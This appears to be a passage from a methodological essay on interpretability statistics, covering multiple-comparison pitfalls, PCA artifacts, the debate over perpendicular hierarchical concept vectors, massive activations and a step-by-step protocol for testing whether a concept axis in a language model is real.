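A valid test on one component becomes less convincing if the researcher looked at many. A model with 32 layers and ten components per layer offers 320 chances to find one that correlates with a label. If the components were unrelated to the label and independent of each other, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.001 would be

1 − 0.999³²⁰ ≈ 27%

Trying three token positions as well would raise the number of chances to 960 and the probability to 62%. With the usual p-value cutoff of 0.05, a researcher who examined only the original 320 would expect 16 false findings. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, the cutoff for each would have to be about 0.00016.

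Layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. This lowers the 27%, but it also makes a false finding look more convincing. If PC3 happens to correlate with the label at layer 14, a similar component will probably do so at layers 13 and 15. A researcher might mistake this for replication, although all three results come from the same chance correlation in the same prompts.

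Searching through many components doesn't produce separation as clean as the difference of means did. With 200 prompts split evenly between two classes, a correlation of 0.23 between class and position along a component is enough for a p-value of 0.001, but the class averages are then only half a standard deviation apart. So I expect searching to explain faint gradients along a component much more often than two well-separated clusters.

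### Right angles between concepts

High dimensions can also produce regular geometry among concepts, and researchers have disagreed about one prominent example. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model's unembedding vectors reflect hierarchies such as dog, mammal, animal. The model has one of these vectors for each token, and in the last step of its computation it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final activation.

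"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" defines the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the final activation, should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammal words and bird words. The paper proves that if such vectors exist, and angles are measured in a particular way, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. The vectors for mutually exclusive categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a shape like a triangle or a pyramid. The paper tests this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, using the models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

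Park and colleagues measure angles after whitening the space, which means rescaling it until the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary have the same variance in every direction and uncorrelated coordinates. In the four-statement example, the true and false statements about cities were at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Park and colleagues' reason for whitening is that it leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the activations undergo the opposite transformation. But when they omitted it, the cosines were no longer close to zero, so the right angles depend on it.

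Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that the geometry is trivial in high dimensions. They applied the original code to categories of random words. One list, from the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The random categories produced similar right angles and polytopes, as did animal categories with an untrained, random unembedding matrix. They also reported right angles between joy and sadness, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

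The polytopes are easier to explain. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2B's space, a few random points practically always form the corners of a polytope. The words will also cluster at the corners. Each nonsense category had roughly 100 words, so if whitened word vectors behaved like uniform noise, two category averages would be √(4 × 2048/200) ≈ 6.4 standard deviations apart. The random-label example showed the same effect with prompts instead of words. Park and colleagues also drew their polytope plots with the same words they had used to estimate the corners.

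The right angles also require the words for "mammal" to be among the words for "animal". Park and colleagues give an example with a meaningless child category, {dog, sandwich, running}, and a parent category that adds {France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose all six word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length d, and each category's vector is the average of its word vectors.

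1. The parent's product with itself is 6 × d/36 = d/6.
2. The child's product with the parent is 3 × d/(3 × 6) = d/6.
3. The two are equal, so (child − parent)·parent = 0.

The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent, although neither category means anything. This happens because the random words are nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions and the child and parent share words. Park and colleagues used a somewhat different estimator, linear discriminant analysis, but they expect it to behave similarly.

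In an online reply, Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Park also disputed the result for joy and sadness, because the critics had plotted the words using vectors for sadness and for all emotions, without estimating one for joy. When both were estimated, the sadness vector had a cosine of 0.22 with the joy vector and 0.68 with the difference between the two. A cosine of 0.68 is far from a right angle, but it is close to the 0.71 that two unrelated vectors of equal length would give, so it isn't evidence for a special structure among emotions.

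One of the new baselines replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosines moved far from zero, and Park and colleagues concluded that the right angles weren't just a product of high dimensions. I don't think this follows. If a concept w and a random parent q are perpendicular, then (w − q)·q = −q·q, which is negative. If w and q also have equal length, the cosine between w − q and q is −0.71. The baseline's cosines would therefore be far from zero even if every pair of unrelated concepts were exactly perpendicular.

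In a second, better baseline, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which breaks the link between vectors and meanings but keeps the overlap between parent and child categories. The right angles remained, which supports the critics. The researchers then estimated each concept from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

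Overlap and dimension alone can't explain that difference. The most direct evidence for real structure came from a related test, in which the researchers estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The projections were scaled so that the predicted value was 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out words were close to 1 with the model's vectors and close to 0 with shuffled vectors. So the model's vectors group words by meaning, and a random category would fail this test even though it passes the visual one.

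In the paper's intervention, adding a plant-to-animal direction shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the directions came from the full word lists, including the words used to measure the shift, so some of the 5.1 could be due to chance. The mammal and reptile shifts also had a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs of words, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that every pair barely shifted.

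Later work supports a real hierarchy with a simpler origin in word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often in text. From this alone, they predicted that the leading components of word vectors would first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did, with or without whitening. The co-occurrence model also produced differences between child and parent vectors that were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent vector.

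*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether concept directions could recover which WordNet categories contain which others. The method consistently beat random baselines, and its best F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false relations, was 77.1 out of 100. This test is more demanding than finding right angles, because a meaningless hierarchy has no correct relations to recover. Nava and Wyart conclude that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry, without a mechanism built for hierarchies.

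## What the leading components leave out

With too few prompts, noise can keep the leading components of PCA from capturing a concept. Even with unlimited prompts, they can leave out a concept that accounts for very little of the variance.

Suppose that activations vary along 50 perpendicular directions, with standard deviations of 50, 49, 48 and so on down to 1. True statements lie at +1 on the last direction and false ones at −1, and truth has no relation to the other 49 coordinates. The total variance is

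50² + 49² + … + 1² = 42,925

PC1 explains 5.8% of the variance, PC2 explains 5.6%, and component 50 explains 0.002%. True and false statements don't overlap at all on component 50. On a plot of PC1 and PC2, they form two clouds with the same centre and spread, so a statement's position doesn't indicate whether it is true. A researcher who wanted to explain 99% of the variance would keep the first 40 components, which also contain no information about truth.

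### Where word-level concepts lie

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether concepts lie in low-variance directions, using 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 27 concepts, which were defined by word pairs and covered verb forms, grammar, meaning and translation. They derived the components from the models' unembedding vectors rather than from a sample of activations.

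When components were added in order from largest variance to smallest, those needed to cover half of a concept direction's squared length held 93% of the variance on average. For random directions, the figure was 76%. It exceeds 50% because a random direction is spread evenly over all the components, most of which have low variance.

This makes random directions the right baseline. On a second measure, which is negative when a direction favours low-variance components, concept directions scored below zero in all 17 models, averaging −0.28. But random directions scored below zero too, between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept directions favoured low-variance components more than random ones did in 13 of the 17 models, and by an average of 0.08 across all 17. The exceptions were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

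Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the words share, which could by itself favour low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features in three models and linear probes in two. The scores were again negative, but these replications are weaker evidence than they appear because random directions score similarly. The probes for Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, compared with −0.175 for random directions in that model. The autoencoder scores, from −0.19 to −0.28, also fall within the range for random directions.

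The result for 13 models is better evidence, but it concerns unembedding vectors, whose leading components may differ from those of a set of activations. The study also covers only word-level concepts, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether abstract concepts such as honesty behave the same way.

To find out what the high-variance components contain instead, they then trained classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the components. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models, even with the cutoff changed to 5% or 20%. The main result still holds for these two models, because their concept directions clearly avoided the high-variance components. On Chinese text, the bottom tenth did better in both models tested. So the leading components carry more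 information about syntax than the trailing ones only in some models, and perhaps only in English. The bottom tenth held less than 3% of the variance, yet classifiers using it identified the part of speech correctly 51% to 63% of the time.

### A few very large numbers

Sometimes one component accounts for most of the variance for a reason unrelated to any concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component's share of the variance in Pythia-160M is 5% for the starting activations, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% from layer 3 to layer 6. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 5% or below. At the last layer it is 64%, but it drops to 6% after the final normalization, which rescales each activation before the model scores the next token. A researcher could therefore report either figure for the last layer, depending on whether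 they took the activations before or after normalization.

Massive activations are values in a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40. Models with such extreme values in their middle layers need only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas models without them need hundreds.

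Very few tokens can cause this. Suppose that one token in 500 has a value of 8,000 in a coordinate where the others are near 0, and that each of the model's 1,536 coordinates otherwise has a standard deviation of 5. By the two-group formula, the large value contributes a variance of

0.002 × 0.998 × 8,000² ≈ 128,000

All other variation totals 38,400, so PC1 would explain 77% of the variance. It would separate one token from the other 499 but not show how those 499 differ.

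The extreme value typically appears in a fixed coordinate at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to remove it by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier formed again inside that channel, which suggests that it has a function. It is still a nuisance in plots, so leaving out the first token is a simple precaution. Studies that take one late token from each prompt already do this.

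Other outlier coordinates can remain. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier findings that outlier dimensions track how common a token is and can dominate cosine similarity. If true statements in a dataset use more common words than false ones, a leading component could separate them by word frequency. Token position also shapes several leading components in GPT-2. Mixing prompt formats can produce a component, just as mixing topics can.

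### Easy features and hard ones

Even without outliers, variance is a poor guide to importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 on-or-off inputs. The easy property was whether one input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of inputs were on among four others. The networks learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in the output. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

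The first two components showed two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy property. With only these components, the network still classified the easy property perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance. Training on more easy properties moved the hard one into even later components.

The networks used their representation of the hard property even though it was faint. Shifting activations along the hard property's difference-of-means direction reversed the answers about that property and left the answers about the easy property unchanged. Reversing the answers about the easy property took a larger shift.

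Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which a network learns properties. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear. A network can also build a complicated property from simpler steps in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. Common properties accounted for more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. In small transformers that answered questions about English sentences, emotional tone accounted for more variance than tense, probably because tone had three possible answers and tense had two.

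There were exceptions. ResNets, a type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although colour was easier to learn. In simple networks, a common combination of training methods produced a slight bias towards hard properties. So a concept's difficulty doesn't reliably predict its share of the variance. But a sentence's topic is probably easier to compute than its truth, so topic could account for far more of the variance even in a model that relies on both.

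### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A researcher might accept a low-dimensional projection because the model still works when restricted to those dimensions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that this check can fail on new data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a vector for the current token (a query) with a vector for each earlier one (a key). The researchers projected the second layer's queries and keys onto a few leading directions, using a method closely related to PCA, and compared the simplified model with the original.

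A simplified model with four dimensions made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An eight-dimensional version did poorly on brackets nested 11 and 12 deep, which was deeper than in training, although the original handled them. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings.

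Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Reducing one attention head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 preserved 75% of the correct predictions of repeated names in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data don't always produce one.

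The researchers' two explanations call for different remedies. If the directions fit only the familiar data, fitting them to a wider range of data should help. If the model represents an important feature weakly, that may not be enough, and the remedy is to keep more dimensions or choose them by something other than variance.

### Labels and whitening

Labels can recover a low-variance concept, but the method matters. Take 200 statements from the example with 50 directions, half of them true. The real difference between the class averages is 2, all of it on component 50. Chance adds a difference of about

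√(4 × 42,924/200) ≈ 29

across the other components, so the difference-of-means direction has a cosine of only about 0.07 with component 50. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights would almost certainly recover component 50 exactly, because no combination of the other 49 coordinates is likely to separate 200 unrelated labels. With thousands of coordinates this protection disappears, since a probe can then separate even random labels.

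A probe can also find the wrong concept. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on a label that an easy property and a hard property predicted equally well. When both were reliable predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A truth probe could similarly learn an easier property that happens to accompany truth in its training prompts.

In the example, whitening reduces the chance difference from 29 to about 1 and raises the cosine of the difference-of-means direction from 0.07 to 0.90. But PCA is not useful afterwards, because every direction then has the same variance.

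Whitening also requires a good estimate of the small variances. If a researcher whitens 200 activations in thousands of dimensions using only the covariance of those activations, every pair of points normally ends up the same distance apart, which erases all the structure. Adding a constant to each variance avoids this, but the constant then determines how much the low-variance directions count.

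Tests of whether whitening helps also need a control. Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening improved the matching of concept directions between languages. Whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and a control with the same variances in random directions did so in 51.0%. Whitening therefore had no measurable benefit in this test, although the right angles in the dispute over hierarchical concepts had depended on it.

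### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA looks for directions that vary more in one set of data than in a background set. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compared it with ordinary PCA and a method of their own. They started from questions such as "What is the official language of France?" and made two kinds of edit: paraphrases, and changes of meaning, such as asking about the currency instead. They recorded how each edit moved the activation. If S and B are the covariance tables for changes of meaning and for paraphrases, contrastive PCA takes the leading eigenvectors of

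S − αB

where α sets the penalty for variation that paraphrases also cause. Their own method uses a ratio instead, and solves

Sv = λ(B + εI)v

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A made-up example shows why α and ε matter:

| Direction | Variance from changes of meaning | Variance from paraphrases | Difference (α = 1) | Ratio (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
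| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 10 |

Direction B is probably the most useful, since it responds clearly to meaning and little to wording. PCA ranks A first, as does contrastive PCA with α = 1, but raising α to 1.1 puts B first. The plain ratio ranks C first, although C hardly varies, while setting ε = 1 puts B first again. With only a few paraphrases and thousands of dimensions, most directions show no paraphrase variance, so the result can depend heavily on ε.

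Dasgupta and colleagues measured how much of the squared distance between two groups of questions with different meanings fell outside the dimensions that each method selected. They call this share nuisance energy, and lower is better. These are their figures for a Llama model:

| Layer | Ratio method | Contrastive PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.732 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.558 |
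| 8 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.885 |
| 12 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.957 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.969 |

PCA missed most of the difference in meaning at every layer shown. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other methods had information about which edits changed the meaning. The size of PCA's disadvantage is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 0.52 for layer 8 and 0.59 for layer 12. In a test with ambiguous edits, PCA's figure at layer 3 was only 0.12, against 0.07 for contrastive PCA. In identifying which model had produced an activation, PCA was 86% accurate, contrastive PCA 89% and the ratio method 95%.

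The part that the ratio method discards carries some meaning. In Mistral-7B, replacing it with the corresponding part from a paraphrase changed the model's predictions more than replacing the selected part did (0.124 versus 0.036, on a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded part may retain some meaning and that the results depend on the edits they chose.

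A simpler way to focus PCA on a concept is to run it on the differences between paired prompts. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 pairs, in which a model either agreed with a user's suggested answer or gave its own. They kept 100 or 150 components, depending on the model, and used the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each of the first ten favoured. One end of these components favoured words such as "reasoning" and "fact", while the other mixed words of agreement, such as "indeed", with unrelated pieces of code, such as "MockMvc".

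Chen and colleagues conclude that the selected components contain noise as well as sycophancy. Their method rescaled both these components and the rest of the activation, and stronger settings made the models more honest fairly consistently (the rank correlation between strength and honesty was 0.92). When they kept only the selected components, the correlation was −0.21.

Their centring step may be part of the problem. Before running PCA, they subtracted the average difference between the paired activations. If sycophancy shifted every pair by the same amount in the same direction, this step would remove that shift completely, and the components would describe only how the pairs differed from one another.

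## How to test an apparent concept axis

No single test detects every artifact, because artifacts have different causes. For example, ordered samples can produce a curve, and too few prompts can produce a gap. The nine steps below start with the data and end with interventions on the model. They cover the five things people can mean by a concept axis: separation, dominance, straightness, transfer and use. Someone who claims only that a direction separates two classes can skip the steps on straightness and use.

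### Step 1: Fix the claim before looking

The researcher first decides which of the five claims to test, because a result that refutes one may be irrelevant to another. The researcher should also choose in advance the layer, token position, prompts, rule for removing outliers and metric for success. If the best layer isn't known, the plan can be to search all layers, provided that the later steps repeat the search.

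*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The failures the paper lists include a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as treating a probe's success as evidence that the network computes the concept. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, so it is fine to browse plots freely as long as the test then uses new prompts.

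If no possible result would count against the claim, the researcher needs to rewrite it. A good plan only ensures that the p-values in later steps are valid, and is not evidence about the model.

### Step 2: Count the independent units

How much evidence of separation do 200 statements provide if they come from 20 templates? Suppose that each template has m statements, and that the projections of two statements from the same template have a correlation of ρ. The effective number of statements is then

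n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 statements and ten per template, the effective sample size is about 36 if the correlation within templates, ρ, is 0.5, and about 22 if ρ is 0.9. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* (Armstrong, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in studies of bacteria. Repeated samples from one person make a cluster look tighter than it should, and differences between people can dominate the plot.

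The remedy is to resample templates instead of statements. Draw 20 templates at random with replacement, keep all the statements from each, and fit the direction to them. Then measure the gap between the classes on the templates the draw missed, about seven of the 20. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps shows how uncertain the separation is.

If that range includes zero, or if one or two templates supply most of the gap, the evidence for separation is weak. Even a clear gap could reflect the writing habits of the one person who wrote all 20 templates. If the same cities appear in every template, the cities are sampling units too, and the researcher should resample both cities and templates.

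### Step 3: Compare the components with shuffled and surrogate data

Dominance requires a component to stand out from what simpler data would produce. The usual first check is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes the version that most people use now:

1. Shuffle each column of the table separately, so that every coordinate keeps its values but loses its relation to the others.
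2. Run PCA on the shuffled table, and repeat this for several shuffles.
3. Accept PC1 if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues.
4. Compare PC2 with the second-largest shuffled eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but breaks up any pattern that runs across columns. Dobriban proved that the method finds all components that are clearly above the noise when there are many dimensions relative to samples and each component involves more than a few coordinates. Activations normally meet the first condition.

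Massive activations violate the second condition. If a single coordinate has most of the variance, it keeps that variance after shuffling, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about as large as the real one. The procedure then stops at PC1 and accepts no components, however much structure the other coordinates have. Strong components that involve many coordinates can also hide weaker ones, because shuffling keeps the variance they add to each column, which raises the threshold for acceptance. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this shadowing. The method can also accept too many components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites simulations on small datasets in which about 65% of the method's errors were overestimates.

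If a component fails this test, either it is no stronger than unrelated coordinates would produce, or a stronger component is masking it. Passing is easy because the coordinates of real activations are always correlated. Passing shows that the activations have some structure, but not that the structure is a concept.

A stricter comparison uses surrogate data, which keep the properties suspected of producing the pattern and are otherwise random. In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham introduced a general method for generating such data for recordings of neurons. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* applies it to a three-way table of times, neurons and sounds. The surrogates keep the averages and covariances along one, two or all three dimensions of the table, and are otherwise as random as possible. Adding the constraints one at a time shows which simple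 property is enough to produce the pattern.

For language models, the three-way table could consist of templates, levels of a concept and activation coordinates. Surrogates would keep the smooth change from level to level and the coordinates' unequal variances, but the levels would not have to follow the same direction in every template. For layers and checkpoints, the natural surrogate is the random walk described earlier.

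The test should use a quantity that the surrogates don't reproduce by design. For example, surrogates that preserve the full covariance matrix of the coordinates also preserve its eigenvalues. Instead of the eigenvalues, the test could use the variance of the level averages or the shape of the path through them.

A result may be non-significant only because the table is small. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotating patterns in brain activity that were significant against such surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the much smaller number of muscle and movement signals.

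### Step 4: Shuffle the labels within topics and repeat the search

The next test of separation asks how often meaningless labels would do as well. Shuffle the labels, rerun the entire analysis, and record the best score. If the researcher originally chose the best of 320 combinations of layer and component, each shuffle must also choose the best of 320. With B shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

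p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles match the real score, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that, without this correction, even a network with random parameters can appear to represent a concept. The researchers replaced all the parameters of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 film reviews. Several combinations of layer and component still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

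Labels should be shuffled within each topic. In the earlier dataset, 80% of the statements about one topic were true and 80% of those about the other were false, so a component that tracks only topic also correlates with truth. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset removes that correlation, which makes the topic component look significant. If we instead shuffle within each topic, both topics keep their 80/20 split, so the topic component scores just as well with shuffled labels and correctly fails the test.

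*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same idea for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

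The researcher must also shuffle labels among the units from step 2. If all ten statements from a template share a label, this means shuffling labels among templates, because shuffling them among individual statements would make the real result look much rarer than it is.

A high p-value means the search alone could explain the separation. A low p-value shows that the component is related to the label, but a component that tracks something else correlated with the label within topics, such as sentence length, will also get a low p-value.

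### Step 5: Change the mix and measure the angle

Rerunning PCA with equal numbers of prompts in each group, and then with each group left out in turn, tests whether a component dominates only because of one mix of prompts. Comparing the results component by component can mislead, because a component's sign is arbitrary and components with similar variance can switch order between runs.

Climate researchers, who use PCA to find patterns in air pressure, know this well. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) examined two patterns over the Southern Hemisphere. In a reconstruction of past weather, the patterns' shares of the variance differed by about one percentage point. In simulations from 17 climate models, the two swapped order between 0% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

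They cite a rule of thumb by the climate scientist Gerald North for predicting such swaps. With N independent samples, the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is about

λ√(2/N)

If two eigenvalues differ by less than this, their order means little. With 20 independent templates, the error is about a third of λ.

Comparing whole subspaces avoids the problem. Put the first two components from one mix into the columns of a table U and those from the other mix into V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles between the two planes. Suppose that the components have swapped places and one has flipped its sign. Then UᵀV is

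[0, 1]
[−1, 0]

The zeros on the diagonal mean that the old PC1 is perpendicular to the new PC1, and the old PC2 is perpendicular to the new PC2. But both singular values are 1, so the two planes are identical.

To follow one particular component, Shields and colleagues pick whichever of the first three most resembles a reference pattern, and flip its sign if the correlation is negative. The pick sometimes depends on how resemblance is measured. Picking the best match is also a form of search, so the shuffles in step 4 should include it.

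Large angles between the axes fitted to two samples are evidence against dominance, as is a component that appears only when one group is present. Small angles are weaker evidence of stability when the samples overlap. Leaving out one of 20 templates keeps 95% of the data the same, so comparing two halves with no templates in common is a stricter test. Even an axis that passes this test may not represent the concept, because a confound present in every group will be just as stable.

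Lower-ranked components also tend to be less stable. Shields and colleagues computed components for overlapping 100-year periods in three simulations. For the first component, 88% to 100% of period pairs had a correlation above 0.8, compared with 30% to 44% for the third.

### Step 6: Test on data that separate the concept from its companions

Checking that an axis works on more prompts of the same kind is a weak test, because those prompts contain the same confounds. The researcher should list the other features that vary with the concept in the original data, then write prompts in which those features vary independently of it. For example, if the formal sentences were also longer, the new prompts should include short formal sentences and long casual ones.

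The direction and the cut-off between classes must both come from the original data. Accuracy needs to be reported separately for each combination of concept and confound, because an average of 55% could mean that accuracy is near chance in every combination, or that it is almost perfect in half of them and close to zero in the other half. The second pattern shows that the direction follows the confound.

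A new format can also shift all the projections by the same amount. The old cut-off then misclassifies prompts, although the direction still ranks them correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so reporting it alongside accuracy shows whether the cut-off or the direction is wrong.

If the direction ranks the new prompts no better than chance, or in reverse order, it does not transfer to them. Passing this test rules out only the confounds that the researcher varied.

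### Step 7: Plot distance against difference in level

One way to test whether a graded concept follows a straight line is to measure the distances between its levels in the full activation space. If the levels lie on a straight line with equal steps, the distance between two levels is proportional to the number of steps between them. If the steps are equal but each goes in a new perpendicular direction, as in the five-sample table, the distance grows only with the square root of that number.

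| Steps apart | Straight line | Perpendicular steps | Straight line with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.12 |

The last column shows why the researcher has to correct for noise. If noise in the averages adds 1 to every squared distance, as in this column, it inflates short distances most and makes the line look bent. The researcher can remove this bias by splitting the prompts for each level into two halves, computing the difference between two levels' averages in each half, and taking the dot product of the two differences. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so on average the dot product equals the true squared distance.

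The levels may not be equally spaced, since they usually come from human ratings. A second check that doesn't depend on the spacing compares the distance from level 1 to level 3 with the sum of the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The two are equal if the levels lie in order on a straight line. If the steps are perpendicular and each has length 1, the distance from level 1 to level 3 is 1.41 instead of 2.

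If the distance between the lowest and highest levels of a concept is clearly less than the sum of the distances between adjacent levels, that is evidence against a single straight axis, although a linear probe may still recover the levels. If the distances do add up, the levels lie on a line, but the line could represent another graded quantity that increases with the concept.

### Step 8: Compare with untrained models and control tasks

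A direction can separate two classes because their prompts use different words, regardless of what the model learned. Running the same analysis on untrained copies of the model tests for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to identify positive film reviews from the activations of a trained BERT model and of 100 copies with random parameters. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

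The trained model may still have information about sentiment. Words such as "awful" get different starting vectors even in a random network, and much of that difference survives random layers. Comparing the trained model with random copies measures what training added. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model were significantly better than the random copies.

A milder comparison keeps the model's learned starting vectors and randomizes only the layers above them. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the starting vectors of place names predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. After random layers, the R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers. So the model builds some spatial structure as it processes a name, but much of that structure is already in the starting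 vectors.

Control tasks test the probe instead of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard:

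| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points of accuracy but could memorize far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). For statements about cities, a similar control would give each city one random label and use it in every template.

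*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control task isn't independent of the activations. The random labels depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information, so a high control score may show only that the activations make words easy to identify. The paper's own method, which extracts information with prompts, scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise.

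If the classes separate equally well in an untrained model's activations, the separation is not evidence of learned structure. Better separation in the trained model suggests that training produced some of that structure, but the model may not use it.

### Step 9: Intervene and compare with random directions

A researcher can test whether the model uses the axis by pushing activations along it by several amounts in each direction, measuring a relevant change in the output, and then repeating this with random directions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for example, uses random pushes of the same size at each token position.

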